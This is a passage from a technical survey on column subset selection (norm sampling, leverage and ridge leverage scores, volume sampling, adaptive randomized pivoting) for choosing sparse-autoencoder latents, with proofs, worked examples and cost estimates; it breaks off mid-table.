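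Wang and Singh tested the effect of duplicate columns on synthetic 50 × 50 matrices. They multiplied a random column by ten and repeated it five times, which gave the copies roughly nine tenths of the total energy. Of 15 draws by norm with replacement, 13 or 14 would then land on copies of that column. The error rose to the maximum that the additive bound allows, and in a further experiment it grew with the number of copies. Drawing without replacement did better throughout. They recommend it in practice, although their theorems cover only draws with replacement. The copies did not harm a variant that recomputes the norms after each selection, using only what the chosen columns leave unexplained.

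Wang and Singh's tests on real data show the same problem without artificial copies. On a photograph, norm sampling selected many columns from a white bar and smooth parts of a face, because bright pixels have large values, and undersampled hair and a tassel that other columns could not reproduce. A second test used genetic data from 89 people, with every entry coded as −1, 0 or 1, so a column's squared norm equals its number of nonzero entries. Similarly, the energy of a latent whose activation is 1 whenever it fires equals the number of tokens on which it fires. On the genetic data, norm sampling had much larger errors than sampling by leverage scores estimated from part of the data.

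## Leverage scores and their guarantees

Norm sampling wastes draws on copies of a long column because a column's norm does not depend on the other columns. Leverage scores depend on all the columns. Ten identical columns split the score that one of them would have alone, so a rule that favours high scores is much less likely to collect copies. The scores take more computation, but they lead to error bounds that are multiples of the best rank-k error instead of fractions of the total energy.

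### Full, rank-k and ridge scores

As before, $v_i(j)$ is the entry of the right singular vector $v_i$ of Z that belongs to latent j. In these terms the energy of latent j is

$$E_j=\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,v_i(j)^2 ,$$

so each direction counts in proportion to its strength. Leverage scores use other weights:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{full:}\quad & \tau_j = z^{(j)\top}(ZZ^\top)^{+}z^{(j)}=\sum_{\sigma_i>0}v_i(j)^2\\
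\text{rank-}k\text{:}\quad & \ell_j^{(k)}=\sum_{i\le k}v_i(j)^2\\
\text{ridge:}\quad & \tau_j^{\lambda}=z^{(j)\top}(ZZ^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}z^{(j)}=\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\,v_i(j)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The full score weights every direction equally, however weak. The rank-k score includes only the top k directions. The ridge score uses a penalty λ > 0 to reduce the weight of weaker directions gradually. A direction with $\sigma_i^2=\lambda$ has a weight of 1/2, and one with $\sigma_i^2=\lambda/100$ has a weight of about 0.01. All of these scores lie between 0 and 1. The full scores add up to the rank of Z, and the rank-k scores add up to k.

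The full score $\tau_j$ is the smallest possible sum of squared weights in a linear combination of the columns of Z that equals column j. A column outside the span of the others must have a weight of 1 on itself, so its score is 1. If there are ten copies of such a column, a weight of 1/10 on each is enough to reproduce it, and each copy's score is 10 × 1/100 = 1/10.

*Block CUR* (Oswal, Jain and colleagues, 2017) describes the rank-k score as how much of a column lies in the span of the top k left singular vectors. This is slightly misleading, because the energy of column j in that span is $\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2v_i(j)^2$, and the score divides each term by $\sigma_i^2$. A column can therefore lie entirely along the strongest direction and still score low if many other columns do the same.

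The earlier 3 × 3 example has squared singular values 9, 4 and 1. Latents 1 and 2 mix the first and third singular directions equally, and latent 3 consists only of the second. With a ridge penalty of 1/2, latent 1 has a leverage score of ½ × 9/9.5 + ½ × 1/1.5 = 0.807.

| Score | Latents 1 and 2, each | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5 | 4 |
| Full leverage | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-1 leverage | 0.5 | 0 |
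| Rank-2 leverage | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ridge leverage, λ = 5 | 0.405 | 0.444 |
| Ridge leverage, λ = 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.889 |

The two latents with the most energy are the worst pair, with an error of 4. Latent 3 comes first under rank-2 leverage and both ridge scores, and pairing it with either of the others gives an error of 1.8, the lowest possible for two columns.

Rank-k scores can jump when the data barely change, which is why Cohen, Musco and Musco (2016) prefer ridge scores in *Input Sparsity Time Low-Rank Approximation via Ridge Leverage Score Sampling*. Suppose latent 3 fires with activation 2.99 instead of 2. Its direction then has energy 8.94, just below the 9 of the strongest direction, so its rank-1 score is 0. At activation 3.01, its direction is the strongest and its score is 1. Between these two activations, the ridge score, with λ set to the best rank-1 error, changes by less than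 0.002.

### Full leverage on long texts and on batches

If the columns of Z are linearly independent, full leverage is useless for choosing among them. The right singular vectors then form a complete basis of the m-dimensional space of latents, the matrix $Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{+}Z$ is the identity, and every latent scores exactly 1. A latent that fires once in a million tokens ties with one that fires on every second token. With much more text than latents, independence is the likely case, since nothing forces an exact linear relation between the activations of different latents. (A dead latent scores 0.)

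When a batch has fewer tokens than the dictionary has latents, the rank of Z is at most the number of tokens. With 4,096 tokens and 65,536 latents, the leverage scores therefore add up to at most 4,096, an average of at most 1/16. The scores now differ between latents, but they also depend on the length of the batch. Adding a token never lowers a score, and with enough text all the scores approach 1.

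Sampled-SAE ranks latents by their pre-activations, where full leverage fails for another reason. Before any rectifier, the table A is the activation vectors times the encoder weights, plus a bias, so its rank is at most d + 1, or 769 for Pythia-160M. Epperly and colleagues point out that leverage scores depend only on a subspace, here the row space of A. If the batch contains at least 769 sufficiently varied tokens, that subspace depends only on the encoder's weights and biases. A selector based on full leverage would therefore keep the same latents for every such batch.

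For these reasons, useful selection rules compute leverage only over the strong directions, using either a cut-off at rank k or a ridge penalty.

### Random sampling by rank-k leverage

Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan proposed in 2008 to draw columns independently with probability $\ell_j^{(k)}/k$. As Papailiopoulos and colleagues report their theorem, on the order of $k\log k/\epsilon^2$ draws are enough to give, with constant probability,

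$$\|Z-CC^{+}Z\|_F\le(1+\epsilon)\,\|Z-Z_k\|_F .$$

For the squared error, Cohen and colleagues report that choosing latents by the same scores works with fewer of them, on the order of $k\log k+k/\epsilon$. Neither count depends on the total number of latents.

A short inequality explains why energies drop out. Let $V_S$ be the table with one row for each selected latent j, containing $v_1(j),\dots,v_k(j)$. If these rows span all k dimensions, then

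$$\|Z-CC^{+}Z\|_F^2\;\le\;\frac{\|Z-Z_k\|_F^2}{\sigma_{\min}(V_S)^2} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. Some combination of the selected columns reproduces the top k directions, but each column also brings along a part outside them, and the combination can amplify those parts. A small $\sigma_{\min}(V_S)$ means that some direction is barely present in the selection and needs large weights. Only the best rank-k error appears in the numerator, so the strong directions cost nothing once the selection covers them. Leverage probabilities favour exactly the rows of the table that provide this cover.

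The logarithm comes from drawing columns independently. Suppose Z consists of k equal-sized groups of identical columns, and the groups are perpendicular to each other. The best rank-k error is zero, so to get within any multiple of it, the sample must contain a column from every group. With 100 groups, this takes 519 draws on average, because the last few groups take many draws to hit. Epperly and colleagues describe the same effect for least-squares problems, where it also rules out a smaller sample size for independent draws.

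The gain over an additive bound is largest when a rank-k approximation is good, because the best rank-k error is then much smaller than the total energy, as Musco and Woodruff (2017) point out in *Sublinear Time Low-Rank Approximation of Positive Semidefinite Matrices*. In the earlier example, where 100 directions capture 99% of the energy, norm sampling needed on the order of 10,000 columns. For an error of at most 1.5% of the total energy, leverage sampling needs $k\log k+k/\epsilon$, or about 660, columns, times a constant the theorem does not specify.

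Like the bound for norm sampling, this one concerns projection and does not cover methods that set the dropped latents to zero.

### Keeping the highest scores

Feature selectors usually take the top of a ranking instead of drawing at random. Ian Jolliffe proposed this rule for leverage scores in 1972, and it worked well in practice for four decades before Papailiopoulos and colleagues explained why. Their version has three steps:

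1. Compute the top k right singular vectors of Z and the rank-k leverage scores.
2. Sort the latents by score, and choose an ε between 0 and 1.
3. Keep latents from the top until their scores add up to more than k − ε, and keep at least k of them.

The result then satisfies

$$\|Z-CC^{+}Z\|_F^2\;<\;\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\,\|Z-Z_k\|_F^2 .$$

With ε = 1/2 the error is less than twice the best rank-k error, and no luck is involved.

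The proof needs only one step beyond the inequality above. Let T be the set of dropped latents. Since $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors,

$$I=V_S^\top V_S+V_T^\top V_T .$$

The largest eigenvalue of the second term is at most its trace, which is the total leverage of the dropped latents and so less than ε. The smallest eigenvalue of the first term, $\sigma_{\min}(V_S)^2$, is therefore more than 1 − ε.

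This argument doesn't require the kept latents to have the highest scores, so it applies to any pool, including one chosen by a norm filter. For any k, if the rank-k leverage scores of the latents outside the pool sum to t < 1, the projection error is at most 1/(1 − t) times the best rank-k error.

The condition is strict, however, because the dropped latents can hold at most ε of the total leverage k, and ε is below 1. For k = 100 and ε = 1/2, the pool must hold 99.5% of the leverage. If 65,536 latents have uniform scores of 100/65,536 each, the rule can drop only 327 of them. Papailiopoulos and colleagues found that this worst case is pessimistic. On synthetic matrices with 1,000 columns and nearly uniform scores, the rule needed almost half the columns to match the best rank-k error. But for k = 100, about 200 columns were enough to bring the squared error along the worst single direction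 to twice the best.

A selector with a fixed pool size loses the guarantee. The earlier example has 100 copies of one column and 900 copies of a slightly shorter, perpendicular one. The rank-2 leverage is 1/100 for each column of the first kind and 1/900 for each of the second. The top 100 columns by leverage are therefore all copies of the first, and the error is 900 out of 1,001, the same as with norms. The threshold rule with ε = 1/2 selects 551 columns, which include both kinds, so its error is zero. Random sampling by leverage protects against copies, but a ranking by leverage can still fill up with them if the copied group is small.

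### Power-law decay

Papailiopoulos and colleagues also ask how many columns the threshold rule keeps if the sorted scores fall as a power law, $\ell_i=\ell_1/i^{1+\eta}$ with η > 0. Their answer is

$$c=\max\left\{\left(\frac{2k}{\epsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\eta}}-1,\;\left(\frac{2k}{\eta\,\epsilon}\right)^{\frac1\eta}-1,\;k\right\}.$$

For k = 100, ε = 1/2 and η = 1, this gives 399 columns, which would be an excellent result. But no matrix has such scores. A leverage score cannot exceed 1, and the scores must add up to k, so

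$$k=\ell_1\sum_i\frac{1}{i^{1+\eta}}<1+\frac1\eta ,$$

which forces η below 1/(k − 1). At k = 10 the exponent 1 + η has to be less than 1.12, and with ε = 1/2 the formula then asks for more than $10^{22}$ columns. Their illustration of very fast decay has the same flaw, with a top score of k − 2kε, or 8 for k = 10 and ε = 0.1. The theorem about the threshold does not rely on the power law and stands.

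Scores can still fall steeply after a flat start. Suppose they stay at 1 for the first few dozen latents, then follow a power law, and sum to 100 over a dictionary of 65,536. With ε = 1/2, the threshold rule keeps about 550 latents if the exponent is 3, just under 5,000 if it is 2, and more than half of the dictionary if it is 1.5. How much the rule shrinks the dictionary therefore depends heavily on the exponent, which has to be measured.

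Papailiopoulos and colleagues measured how leverage scores decay in 16 data sets, including social networks, citation networks, shopping records, word counts and medical images. For k = 10, they plotted the 1,000 highest scores and found that power laws fitted well, many with exponents above 1 and a few below. A fitted curve can break the limit above at its top, where the real scores flatten out. At k = 30 and k = 100 the decay was smoother, as they expected, because all scores are equal once k reaches the rank of the matrix. None of the data came from a neural network, and a dictionary of latents probably calls for a k far above 10.

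In their direct comparisons, the deterministic rule did about as well as random leverage sampling, even when the scores decayed slowly. On a 3,000 × 3,000 matrix of Enron emails, with k = 10 and 300 columns, its error was 0.68 times the best rank-10 error, compared with 0.76 for the best of ten random samples. On yeast protein data, with k = 50 and 51 columns, the deterministic rule scored 1.10 and random sampling 1.09. The deterministic rule did worse on the protein data when they measured only the largest missed direction.

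### Ridge leverage sampling

Cohen and colleagues set the penalty to

$$\lambda=\frac{\|Z-Z_k\|_F^2}{k} ,$$

the best rank-k error divided by k. With this choice, the ridge scores add up to at most 2k. Each of the top k directions contributes at most 1, and each later direction contributes at most $\sigma_i^2/\lambda$, which comes to k over all of them. The sum is also never below k, so the scores behave much like rank-k leverage without the sharp cut-off.

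If we sample $O(k\log k+k/\epsilon)$ columns with probability proportional to these scores, then with constant probability the squared projection error is at most 1 + ε times the best rank-k error. The sample also contains a subset of about $k/\epsilon$ columns that is just as good, and this size matches the lower limit for general matrices up to a constant. If we instead sample $O(k\log k/\epsilon^2)$ columns and rescale each according to its probability, then for every projection onto k dimensions, the error on the sample is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the error on all of Z. The sample can therefore replace the full matrix when finding the best k directions or clustering tokens into k groups.

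These results hold for overestimated scores too, and the sample size then grows in proportion to their sum.

McCurdy (2018), in *Ridge Regression and Provable Deterministic Ridge Leverage Score Sampling*, applies the threshold rule to ridge scores. The rule keeps the columns with the highest scores, again at least k of them, until the scores left out add up to less than ε. For ε below 1/4, the squared projection error is at most 1 + 4ε times the best rank-k error, and none of the guarantees require rescaling the kept columns. McCurdy also gives a column count for power-law decay and concludes that an exponent of 2 or more makes the number of columns proportional to k. Ridge scores are at most 1 and add up to at least k, so an exact power law with exponent 2 is possible only for k = 1.

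McCurdy tried the rule on 274 brain tumour samples with 68,522 molecular measurements each. With k = 3 and ε = 0.1, it kept 1,512 columns, or 2.2% (the paper prints 0.02%). Predictions of two clinical markers from these columns were close to predictions from all 68,522. But all the columns it kept measure RNA levels, and none record gene mutations or copy numbers, although one of the two markers was a mutation. This is probably because a ridge score cannot exceed $E_j/(E_j+\lambda)$, and the column for a mutation present in a few patients has little energy compared with columns for expression levels that vary across all patients.

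### Can column norm stand in for leverage?

Oozeer and colleagues chose norms over leverage scores to save computation, and there is a sense in which norm approximates leverage. Because no squared singular value exceeds $\sigma_1^2$, every weight in the ridge score lies between $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_1^2+\lambda)$ and $\sigma_i^2/\lambda$, and so

$$\frac{E_j}{\sigma_1^2+\lambda}\;\le\;\tau_j^\lambda\;\le\;\frac{E_j}{\lambda} .$$

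The two sides differ by a factor of $1+\sigma_1^2/\lambda$, which is the same for every latent. As λ grows, this factor tends to 1 and the ridge scores become proportional to energy. As λ shrinks towards zero, each weight $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)$ with $\sigma_i>0$ tends to 1, and the ridge scores approach the full leverage scores.

Norm therefore approximates leverage well if λ is much larger than the energy of the strongest direction. With the penalty of Cohen and colleagues, this happens only when low-rank approximation fails. If λ is at least M times $\sigma_1^2$, then the energy outside the top k directions, which equals kλ, is at least M times the energy inside them. Agreement to within 10% requires M = 10, in which case the top k directions hold at most 1/11 of the energy.

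A few frequent latents are enough to break the approximation. Suppose 60 latents are active per token, all activations equal 1, and ten latents fire on half of all tokens. The direction that gives every token equal weight then carries at least 4% of the total energy, because the frequent latents all have a large component along it. For k = 100, λ is at most 1% of the total. The factor $1+\sigma_1^2/\lambda$ is then more than 5, so the bounds no longer guarantee that norm and ridge leverage agree closely. In the 3 × 3 example, latent 3 has the smallest norm but the highest ridge score for every λ below 11. The rule of Cohen and colleagues gives a λ of at most 5 there.

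Ranking by norm works better when latents seldom fire together. If all columns are perpendicular, the ridge score is $E_j/(E_j+\lambda)$, which increases with energy, so ranking by norm and ranking by ridge score give the same order at every λ. Overlap with other columns lowers a score below this maximum but doesn't change the norm. Even without overlap, the two give different sampling probabilities. Latents with energies of 100λ and 10,000λ both score about 1, but norm sampling draws the second a hundred times as often.

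Oozeer and colleagues appear to compute the score they label "Leverage" by adding a constant to the squared norm. This does not bring the squared norm any closer to a ridge leverage score, because λ has to go inside the inverse. With their value of λ = 0.01, a true ridge score would be close to full leverage on any direction with an energy well above 0.01. Norm is a good substitute in the opposite limit, where λ is much larger than the energy.

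### Computing cost for 65,536 latents

For a Sampled-SAE batch of 4,096 tokens of width 768, the encoder's matrix multiplication takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ multiplications. Column norms add at most 2.7 × 10⁸, which is negligible. Exact leverage scores for a dense 4,096 × 65,536 table need about 65,536 × 4,096², or 1.1 × 10¹², by the general rule that Epperly and colleagues give. That is about five times as many as the encoder needs.

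The tables here, however, have structure that reduces the computation. Raw pre-activations have rank at most 769, and working in that many dimensions lets exact ridge scores be computed with less than half the computation of the encoder. After the sparsity rule, the table has only 60 nonzero entries per token, and most of the computation goes into inverting the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $ZZ^\top+\lambda I$, which takes about 7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications. Setting the penalty λ also requires the top k eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. Ridge scores still take far more work than norms, but they would not increase the computation in a training step severalfold.

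Longer texts need other methods. A million tokens with 60 active latents each give 60 million nonzero entries, which fit in about half a gigabyte. Iterative methods for the top k singular vectors multiply by Z repeatedly, and for k = 100 each round takes about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, so rank-k scores are easy to compute. Exact ridge scores are harder because the table of inner products between all pairs of latents has 4.3 billion entries, or 17 gigabytes at four bytes each, and factoring it takes about 10¹⁴ multiplications. One could do this once for a trained autoencoder, but it would be impractical at every training step.

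Cohen and colleagues avoid most of this work with a recursive scheme. It relies on the fact that adding a column to a matrix never raises the ridge scores of the existing columns. (Rank-k scores lack this property; in the 3 × 3 example, two more copies of latent 3 would raise its rank-1 score from 0 to 1/3.) Ridge scores computed against a random half of the latents are therefore never too low, and overestimates are safe. The algorithm draws a random half of the columns, reduces that half to a small sample by calling itself, scores all columns against the small sample, and draws the final selection. Its running time is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries plus a term of order $Nk^2$. Epperly and colleagues describe a different shortcut, which first compresses the matrix with random projections, and note that crude estimates are enough in practice.

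The same paper by Cohen and colleagues gives an algorithm that reads the matrix once, column by column, and stores few columns. An autoencoder produces Z row by row, one token at a time, so no column is complete until the text ends. One can apply the algorithm's summary, called a Frequent Directions sketch, to the rows instead, but with about $\ell k$ stored rows it guarantees each ridge score only to within 1/ℓ. The average score is between k/m and 2k/m, or about 0.002 for k = 100 and m = 65,536. An error below k/m requires ℓ to exceed m/k, and so more than m stored rows of length m, which take as much memory as the full table of inner products. Up to a few million tokens, it is easier to store the sparse Z and read it by columns afterwards.

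The sample sizes are a greater obstacle than the computing time. If the columns are close to perpendicular and energy falls in proportion to 1/rank, the top 100 directions hold only 44% of the energy. A bound of 1.1 times the best rank-100 error then allows the selection to lose 61% of the total energy. The best rank-k error falls to 20% only at a k of about 6,000, where $k\log k$ is 52,000, four fifths of the dictionary. In this case, keeping the 6,000 latents with the most energy gives the same 20% error. Leverage sampling can help with latents only if their columns overlap enough for a much smaller number of directions to describe Z well. Even then, Epperly and colleagues advise anyone computing leverage scores for a regression problem to test other selection methods, such as volume sampling, which can be more accurate for a similar amount of computation.

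## Volume sampling and adaptive selection

Leverage sampling draws each latent independently, so it can still pick two copies of the same column. Volume sampling instead draws a whole set of latents at once and is unlikely to choose a set containing near-duplicates. Its error guarantee is the best possible when it selects exactly k columns, and when it selects more, it avoids the logarithmic factor that independent draws require.

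### The squared volume of a set

For a set S of c latents, let $Z_S$ be the matrix of their columns. Deshpande, Rademacher and colleagues (2006), in *Matrix Approximation and Projective Clustering via Volume Sampling*, introduced the rule that picks S with probability

$$P(S)=\frac{\det(Z_S^\top Z_S)}{\sum_{|R|=c}\det(Z_R^\top Z_R)} .$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box that has the c columns as its edges. For a single latent it is the energy, so volume sampling with c = 1 is norm sampling. For two latents whose columns meet at an angle θ, it is

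$$E_1E_2-\langle z^{(1)},z^{(2)}\rangle^2=E_1E_2\,(1-\cos^2\theta) .$$

Suppose three latents each have energy 1, the first two have a cosine of 0.99, and the third is perpendicular to both. The squared volume is 0.0199 for the two near-duplicates and 1 for each of the other pairs. Volume sampling therefore picks the near-duplicates together with probability 1%, compared with 33% for uniform sampling of pairs, and it never picks two exact copies together.

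Volume sampling can still favor near-duplicates if their energy is high enough. If each has energy 100, the three pairs have squared volumes 199, 100 and 100, so both near-duplicates are picked about half the time. That pair also has the smallest error, 1, because it loses only the third latent. Keeping one near-duplicate and the third latent gives an error of 1.99.

Three columns can be redundant even if no two of them are similar. Suppose latent 1 fires on one group of tokens, latent 2 on another group of the same size, and latent 3 on both groups, always with activation 1. No two columns have a cosine above 0.71, but the third is the sum of the first two, so the box is flat and its volume is zero. *Efficient volume sampling for row/column subset selection* (Deshpande and Rademacher, 2010) gives the general rule that adding a latent multiplies the squared volume by the part of its energy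 outside the span of the latents already in the set.

Volume sampling solves the earlier problem with ten copies of one column and nine perpendicular columns. Every set of ten latents with nonzero volume contains one copy and all nine perpendicular columns, so the projection error is always zero. This benefit depends on projection. If the selector instead sets the dropped latents to zero, keeping the ten copies can still be slightly better.

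Volume sampling also cannot select more latents than the rank of the matrix, so it could not have chosen the 6,000 latents in the largest Sampled-SAE pool from a batch of 4,096 tokens.

Volume sampling is closely related to determinantal point processes, which, as Belhadji, Bardenet and Chainais (2018), in *A determinantal point process for column subset selection*, recount, began as models for beams of fermions in quantum optics. A determinantal point process is a random set S with a symmetric matrix K, its kernel, such that for every fixed set T

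$$P(T\subseteq S)=\det(K_T) ,$$

where $K_T$ contains the rows and columns of K that belong to T. A single latent i is in S with probability $K_{ii}$, and two latents i and j are both in S with probability $K_{ii}K_{jj}-K_{ij}^2$. Independent choices would give $K_{ii}K_{jj}$, so no pair appears together more often than it would by independent choice. The size of S is usually random. Volume sampling fixes the size, and the formula then holds exactly only if c equals the rank of Z.

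### The error with exactly k columns

The expected projection error of volume sampling has an exact formula. Multiplying the squared volume of S by the unexplained energy of another latent j gives the squared volume of S together with j. Summing over all j outside S,

$$\text{err}(S)\,\det(Z_S^\top Z_S)=\sum_{j\notin S}\det(Z_{S\cup j}^\top Z_{S\cup j}) .$$

Now add this up over all sets S of size c. Each set of c + 1 latents appears c + 1 times on the right, once for each latent that could be j. Let $e_c$ be the sum of all products of c different squared singular values of Z, which equals the sum of the squared volumes of all sets of c latents. Then

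$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{err}(S)=(c+1)\,\frac{e_{c+1}}{e_c}\;\le\;\frac{c+1}{c+1-k}\,\|Z-Z_k\|_F^2\qquad\text{for every }k\le c .$$

The inequality holds because every term of $e_{c+1}$ is a product with at least c + 1 − k factors from beyond the top k singular values. Removing one such factor leaves a term of $e_c$.

When c = k, this is the theorem of Deshpande and colleagues that the expected squared error of k sampled columns is at most k + 1 times the best rank-k error. In the 3 × 3 example with k = 2, the pair of overlapping latents has a squared volume of 9 and each of the other pairs has 20. The expected error is 108/49, or about 2.2, and the bound is 3. A single draw can do worse than the average, but at least one set must do as well, so every matrix has k columns that meet the bound.

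No method of choosing k columns can guarantee a factor below k + 1. Dereziński, Khanna and Mahoney (2020), in *Improved guarantees and a multiple-descent curve for Column Subset Selection and the Nyström method*, state that for every k below the number of columns, there are matrices for which the factor is as close to k + 1 as desired, whichever k columns are chosen. The earlier latents B and C, which fire on the same 500 tokens with slightly different activations, come close to this limit for k = 1, since keeping either one gives an error of 19.8, which is 1.98 times the best rank-1 error of 10.

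The worst case can also occur with realistic latents at larger k. Suppose the tokens fall into four equal groups, and one latent fires on groups 1 and 2, another on 3 and 4, a third on 1 and 3, and a fourth on 2 and 4. The first two columns have the same sum as the last two, so any three columns determine the fourth. If the activations vary slightly from token to token, the best rank-3 approximation spreads the resulting error over all four latents. If we instead keep three of the actual columns, we have to approximate the fourth by combining them with weights 1, 1 and −1, which adds up the variation in all four columns. Whichever latent we drop, the error is about four times the best rank-3 error.

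### Taking more than k columns

The factor (c + 1)/(c + 1 − k) falls quickly as c grows. It reaches 1 + ε at

$$c=k+\frac{k}{\epsilon}-1 .$$

For k = 100, volume sampling needs 199 columns to bring the expected error to at most twice the best rank-100 error, and 1,099 columns to bring it to at most 1.1 times. In *Determinantal Point Processes in Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, Dereziński and Mahoney (2020) contrast this with the $k\log k$ columns that leverage sampling needs. The volume bound holds at once for every k up to c, the number of columns drawn, so nobody has to choose k before sampling.

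Dereziński and Mahoney describe this number of columns as optimal in the worst case. The term k/ε comes from the need to average out what is unique to each column. Suppose many latents share one firing pattern, and each has a small private pattern with energy δ², perpendicular to everything else. If we keep s of them, the best substitute for a dropped latent is close to the average of the kept ones. The error is then the dropped latent's private energy, δ², plus δ²/s from the private patterns in the average. The best rank-1 approximation of a large group has an error of about δ² per latent, so reaching a factor of 1 + ε takes 1/ε latents. With k such groups, it takes k/ε.

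In *Adaptive Sampling and Fast Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*, Deshpande and Vempala constructed matrices for which no set of k/(2ε) rows gives a rank-k approximation this good. The same limit applies to columns. Belhadji and colleagues point out that the rank-k leverage scores in this worst case are all equal, so leverage sampling becomes uniform sampling.

In the earlier case of 65,536 perpendicular columns with energies proportional to 1/rank, keeping the 6,000 strongest latents loses 20% of the energy. Volume sampling 6,000 latents has an expected loss of about 32% by the exact formula, and the upper bound is about 43% at the most favourable k. Perpendicular columns don't overlap, so avoiding redundancy gains nothing, and drawing at random increases the error.

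### Draw by norm, subtract, draw again

Adaptive sampling is a simpler way to avoid redundancy. It draws some columns by norm, subtracts from every column its projection onto the span of the drawn ones, and then draws again according to the norms of what remains. A copy of a drawn column becomes zero after the subtraction, so it cannot be drawn in a later round.

The additive bound for norm sampling applies to each round. If a round draws c latents, the expected new error is at most the best rank-k error plus k/c times the error before the round. With ε = k/c, the expected error after t rounds is at most

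$$\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\,\|Z-Z_k\|_F^2+\epsilon^t\,\|Z\|_F^2 .$$

Deshpande and colleagues proved that the additive error falls exponentially with the number of such rounds. For k = 100, three rounds of 1,000 draws each reduce the additive error to 0.1% of the total energy, but the bound also multiplies the best rank-k error by 1.11. Norm sampling in a single round needs 100,000 draws for the same additive error.

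Each round can draw as few as one latent, which brings the method close to volume sampling. In the 3 × 3 example, after we draw latent 1, latent 2 has 1.8 units of energy left and latent 3 still has 4. The method draws the overlapping pair with probability 22%, compared with 18% under volume sampling and 40% if we draw two different latents by their original norms without subtracting.

Grigori and Xue (2026), in *Incremental Column Subset Selection via Conditional Determinantal Point Processes*, show where the remaining difference comes from. The probability of drawing c latents in a particular order is

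$$\frac{\det(Z_S^\top Z_S)}{r_1r_2\cdots r_c} ,$$

where $r_i$ is the projection error that remains before the i-th draw. The numerator is the squared volume, but the denominator depends on the order, so the method favours sequences that remove a lot of error early. For exact volume sampling, the probability of each draw must also reflect how much volume the later draws could add.

One-at-a-time sampling can make a set up to k! times as likely to be chosen as it is under volume sampling, which weakens the error bound to (k + 1)! times the best rank-k error, or about 40 million times for k = 10. Deshpande and Rademacher gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for exact volume sampling. It uses the characteristic polynomials of the residual matrices to compute the probabilities for each draw, which is slow for a large Z.

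### Adaptive randomized pivoting

Cortinovis and Kressner (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Pivoting for Column Subset Selection, DEIM, and Low-Rank Approximation*, avoid these polynomials by working with the singular vectors instead of Z. Let V be the table with one row per latent that contains its entries $v_1(j),\dots,v_k(j)$ in the top k right singular vectors. The algorithm is:

1. Draw a latent with probability proportional to the squared length of its row in V. On the first draw, this is leverage sampling.
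2. Subtract from every row its component along the drawn row.
3. Repeat with the new lengths until k latents have been drawn.

The expected squared projection error is at most k + 1 times the best rank-k error, the same optimal factor as for volume sampling on Z. If V comes from a faster approximate method, the bound holds with that approximation's error in place of the best rank-k error.

The order of the draws no longer affects the probability. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, so the squared lengths of the rows add up to k at the start. Each subtraction removes one dimension and reduces this total by exactly 1. The denominators are therefore k, k − 1, and so on down to 1, whichever latents come up. Adding up the k! possible orders gives

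$$P(S)=\det(V_S)^2 ,$$

which is volume sampling on V.

Cortinovis and Kressner remark that their algorithm samples from a determinantal process. Epperly (2025) developed this connection in *Adaptive Randomized Pivoting and Volume Sampling* and used it to prove the error bound in a new way. The proof treats the approximation as a regression problem that predicts a token's entries for all latents from its entries for k of them. By an existing theorem, choosing the k entries by volume sampling gives an expected squared error of k + 1 times the smallest possible.

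Once V is available, the algorithm takes on the order of $mk^2$ operations. For 65,536 latents and k = 100, this is about 7 × 10⁸, compared with 6 × 10⁹ for one round of the iterative method for finding V from a million tokens.

Epperly also describes a faster version that uses rejection. It proposes latents by leverage score and accepts each with probability equal to the fraction of its squared row length that remains after projecting out the accepted rows, so it always rejects an exact copy of an accepted latent. After i acceptances, it accepts the next proposal with probability (k − i)/k, so k = 100 takes 519 proposals on average. Leverage sampling also needed an average of 519 draws to hit 100 groups of identical columns, but the rejection version keeps only 100 latents.

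### Sampling on Z or on its top k directions

Volume sampling on Z and on V have the same worst-case factor but can select different latents. Belhadji and colleagues describe volume sampling on Z as a two-step process. It first draws a set of k singular directions with probability proportional to the product of their squared singular values, then draws k latents with probability proportional to the squared volume of their coordinates in those directions. Sampling on V skips the first step and always uses the top k directions.

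Ignoring the weaker directions can reduce the error. In the 3 × 3 example with k = 2, the two overlapping latents have identical rows in V, so sampling on V never picks both. The expected error is 1.8 for sampling on V and 2.2 for volume sampling on Z.

But a latent that lies entirely in weaker directions then has no chance of selection. In the earlier example of latents A, B and C, if A fires on its single token with activation 2, the squared singular values are 1,000 for what B and C have in common, 10 for their difference, and 4 for A. With k = 2, sampling on V always selects B and C, with an error of 4. Volume sampling on Z includes A 29% of the time, and its expected error is 8.5. The optimal factor of k + 1 therefore does not indicate whether a method can ever select a given latent.

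Belhadji and colleagues also give a bound for sampling on V that can be better than k + 1. If only p of the m latents have nonzero rank-k leverage, the expected squared error is at most

$$1+\beta\,k\,\frac{p-k}{m-k}$$

times the best rank-k error. Here β is the largest squared singular value beyond the top k, divided by the average of all those beyond the top k. Suppose k = 100 and 6,000 of 65,536 latents have nonzero leverage. If the remaining singular values are equal, β is 1 and the factor is about 10 instead of 101. If the squared singular values fall in proportion to 1/rank, however, β is about 100 and the formula gives roughly 900, so k + 1 is the better bound. The refinement helps only when the energy outside the top k directions is spread evenly.

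### Ridge leverage as an inclusion probability

A smoother version allows the number of latents to vary. For a penalty λ > 0, let $L=Z^\top Z/\lambda$ and select each set S, of any size, with probability

$$P(S)=\frac{\det(L_S)}{\det(I+L)} .$$

Dereziński and Mahoney state the theorem that connects this process to the previous section: the probability that latent j is in S is exactly its ridge leverage score $\tau_j^\lambda$. The proof is short. The process has the kernel $K=L(I+L)^{-1}$, and therefore

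$$P(j\in S)=K_{jj}=\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\,v_i(j)^2=\tau_j^\lambda .$$

The average size of S is the sum of the ridge scores. With the penalty that Cohen and colleagues recommend, this is between k and 2k latents.

Each of the other methods also includes latent j with probability $\sum_i w_i\,v_i(j)^2$, where the weights $w_i$ depend on the method. The last two columns of the table give the inclusion probabilities for the 3 × 3 example.

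| Random set | Weight $w_i$ | Latents 1 and 2, each | Latent 3 |
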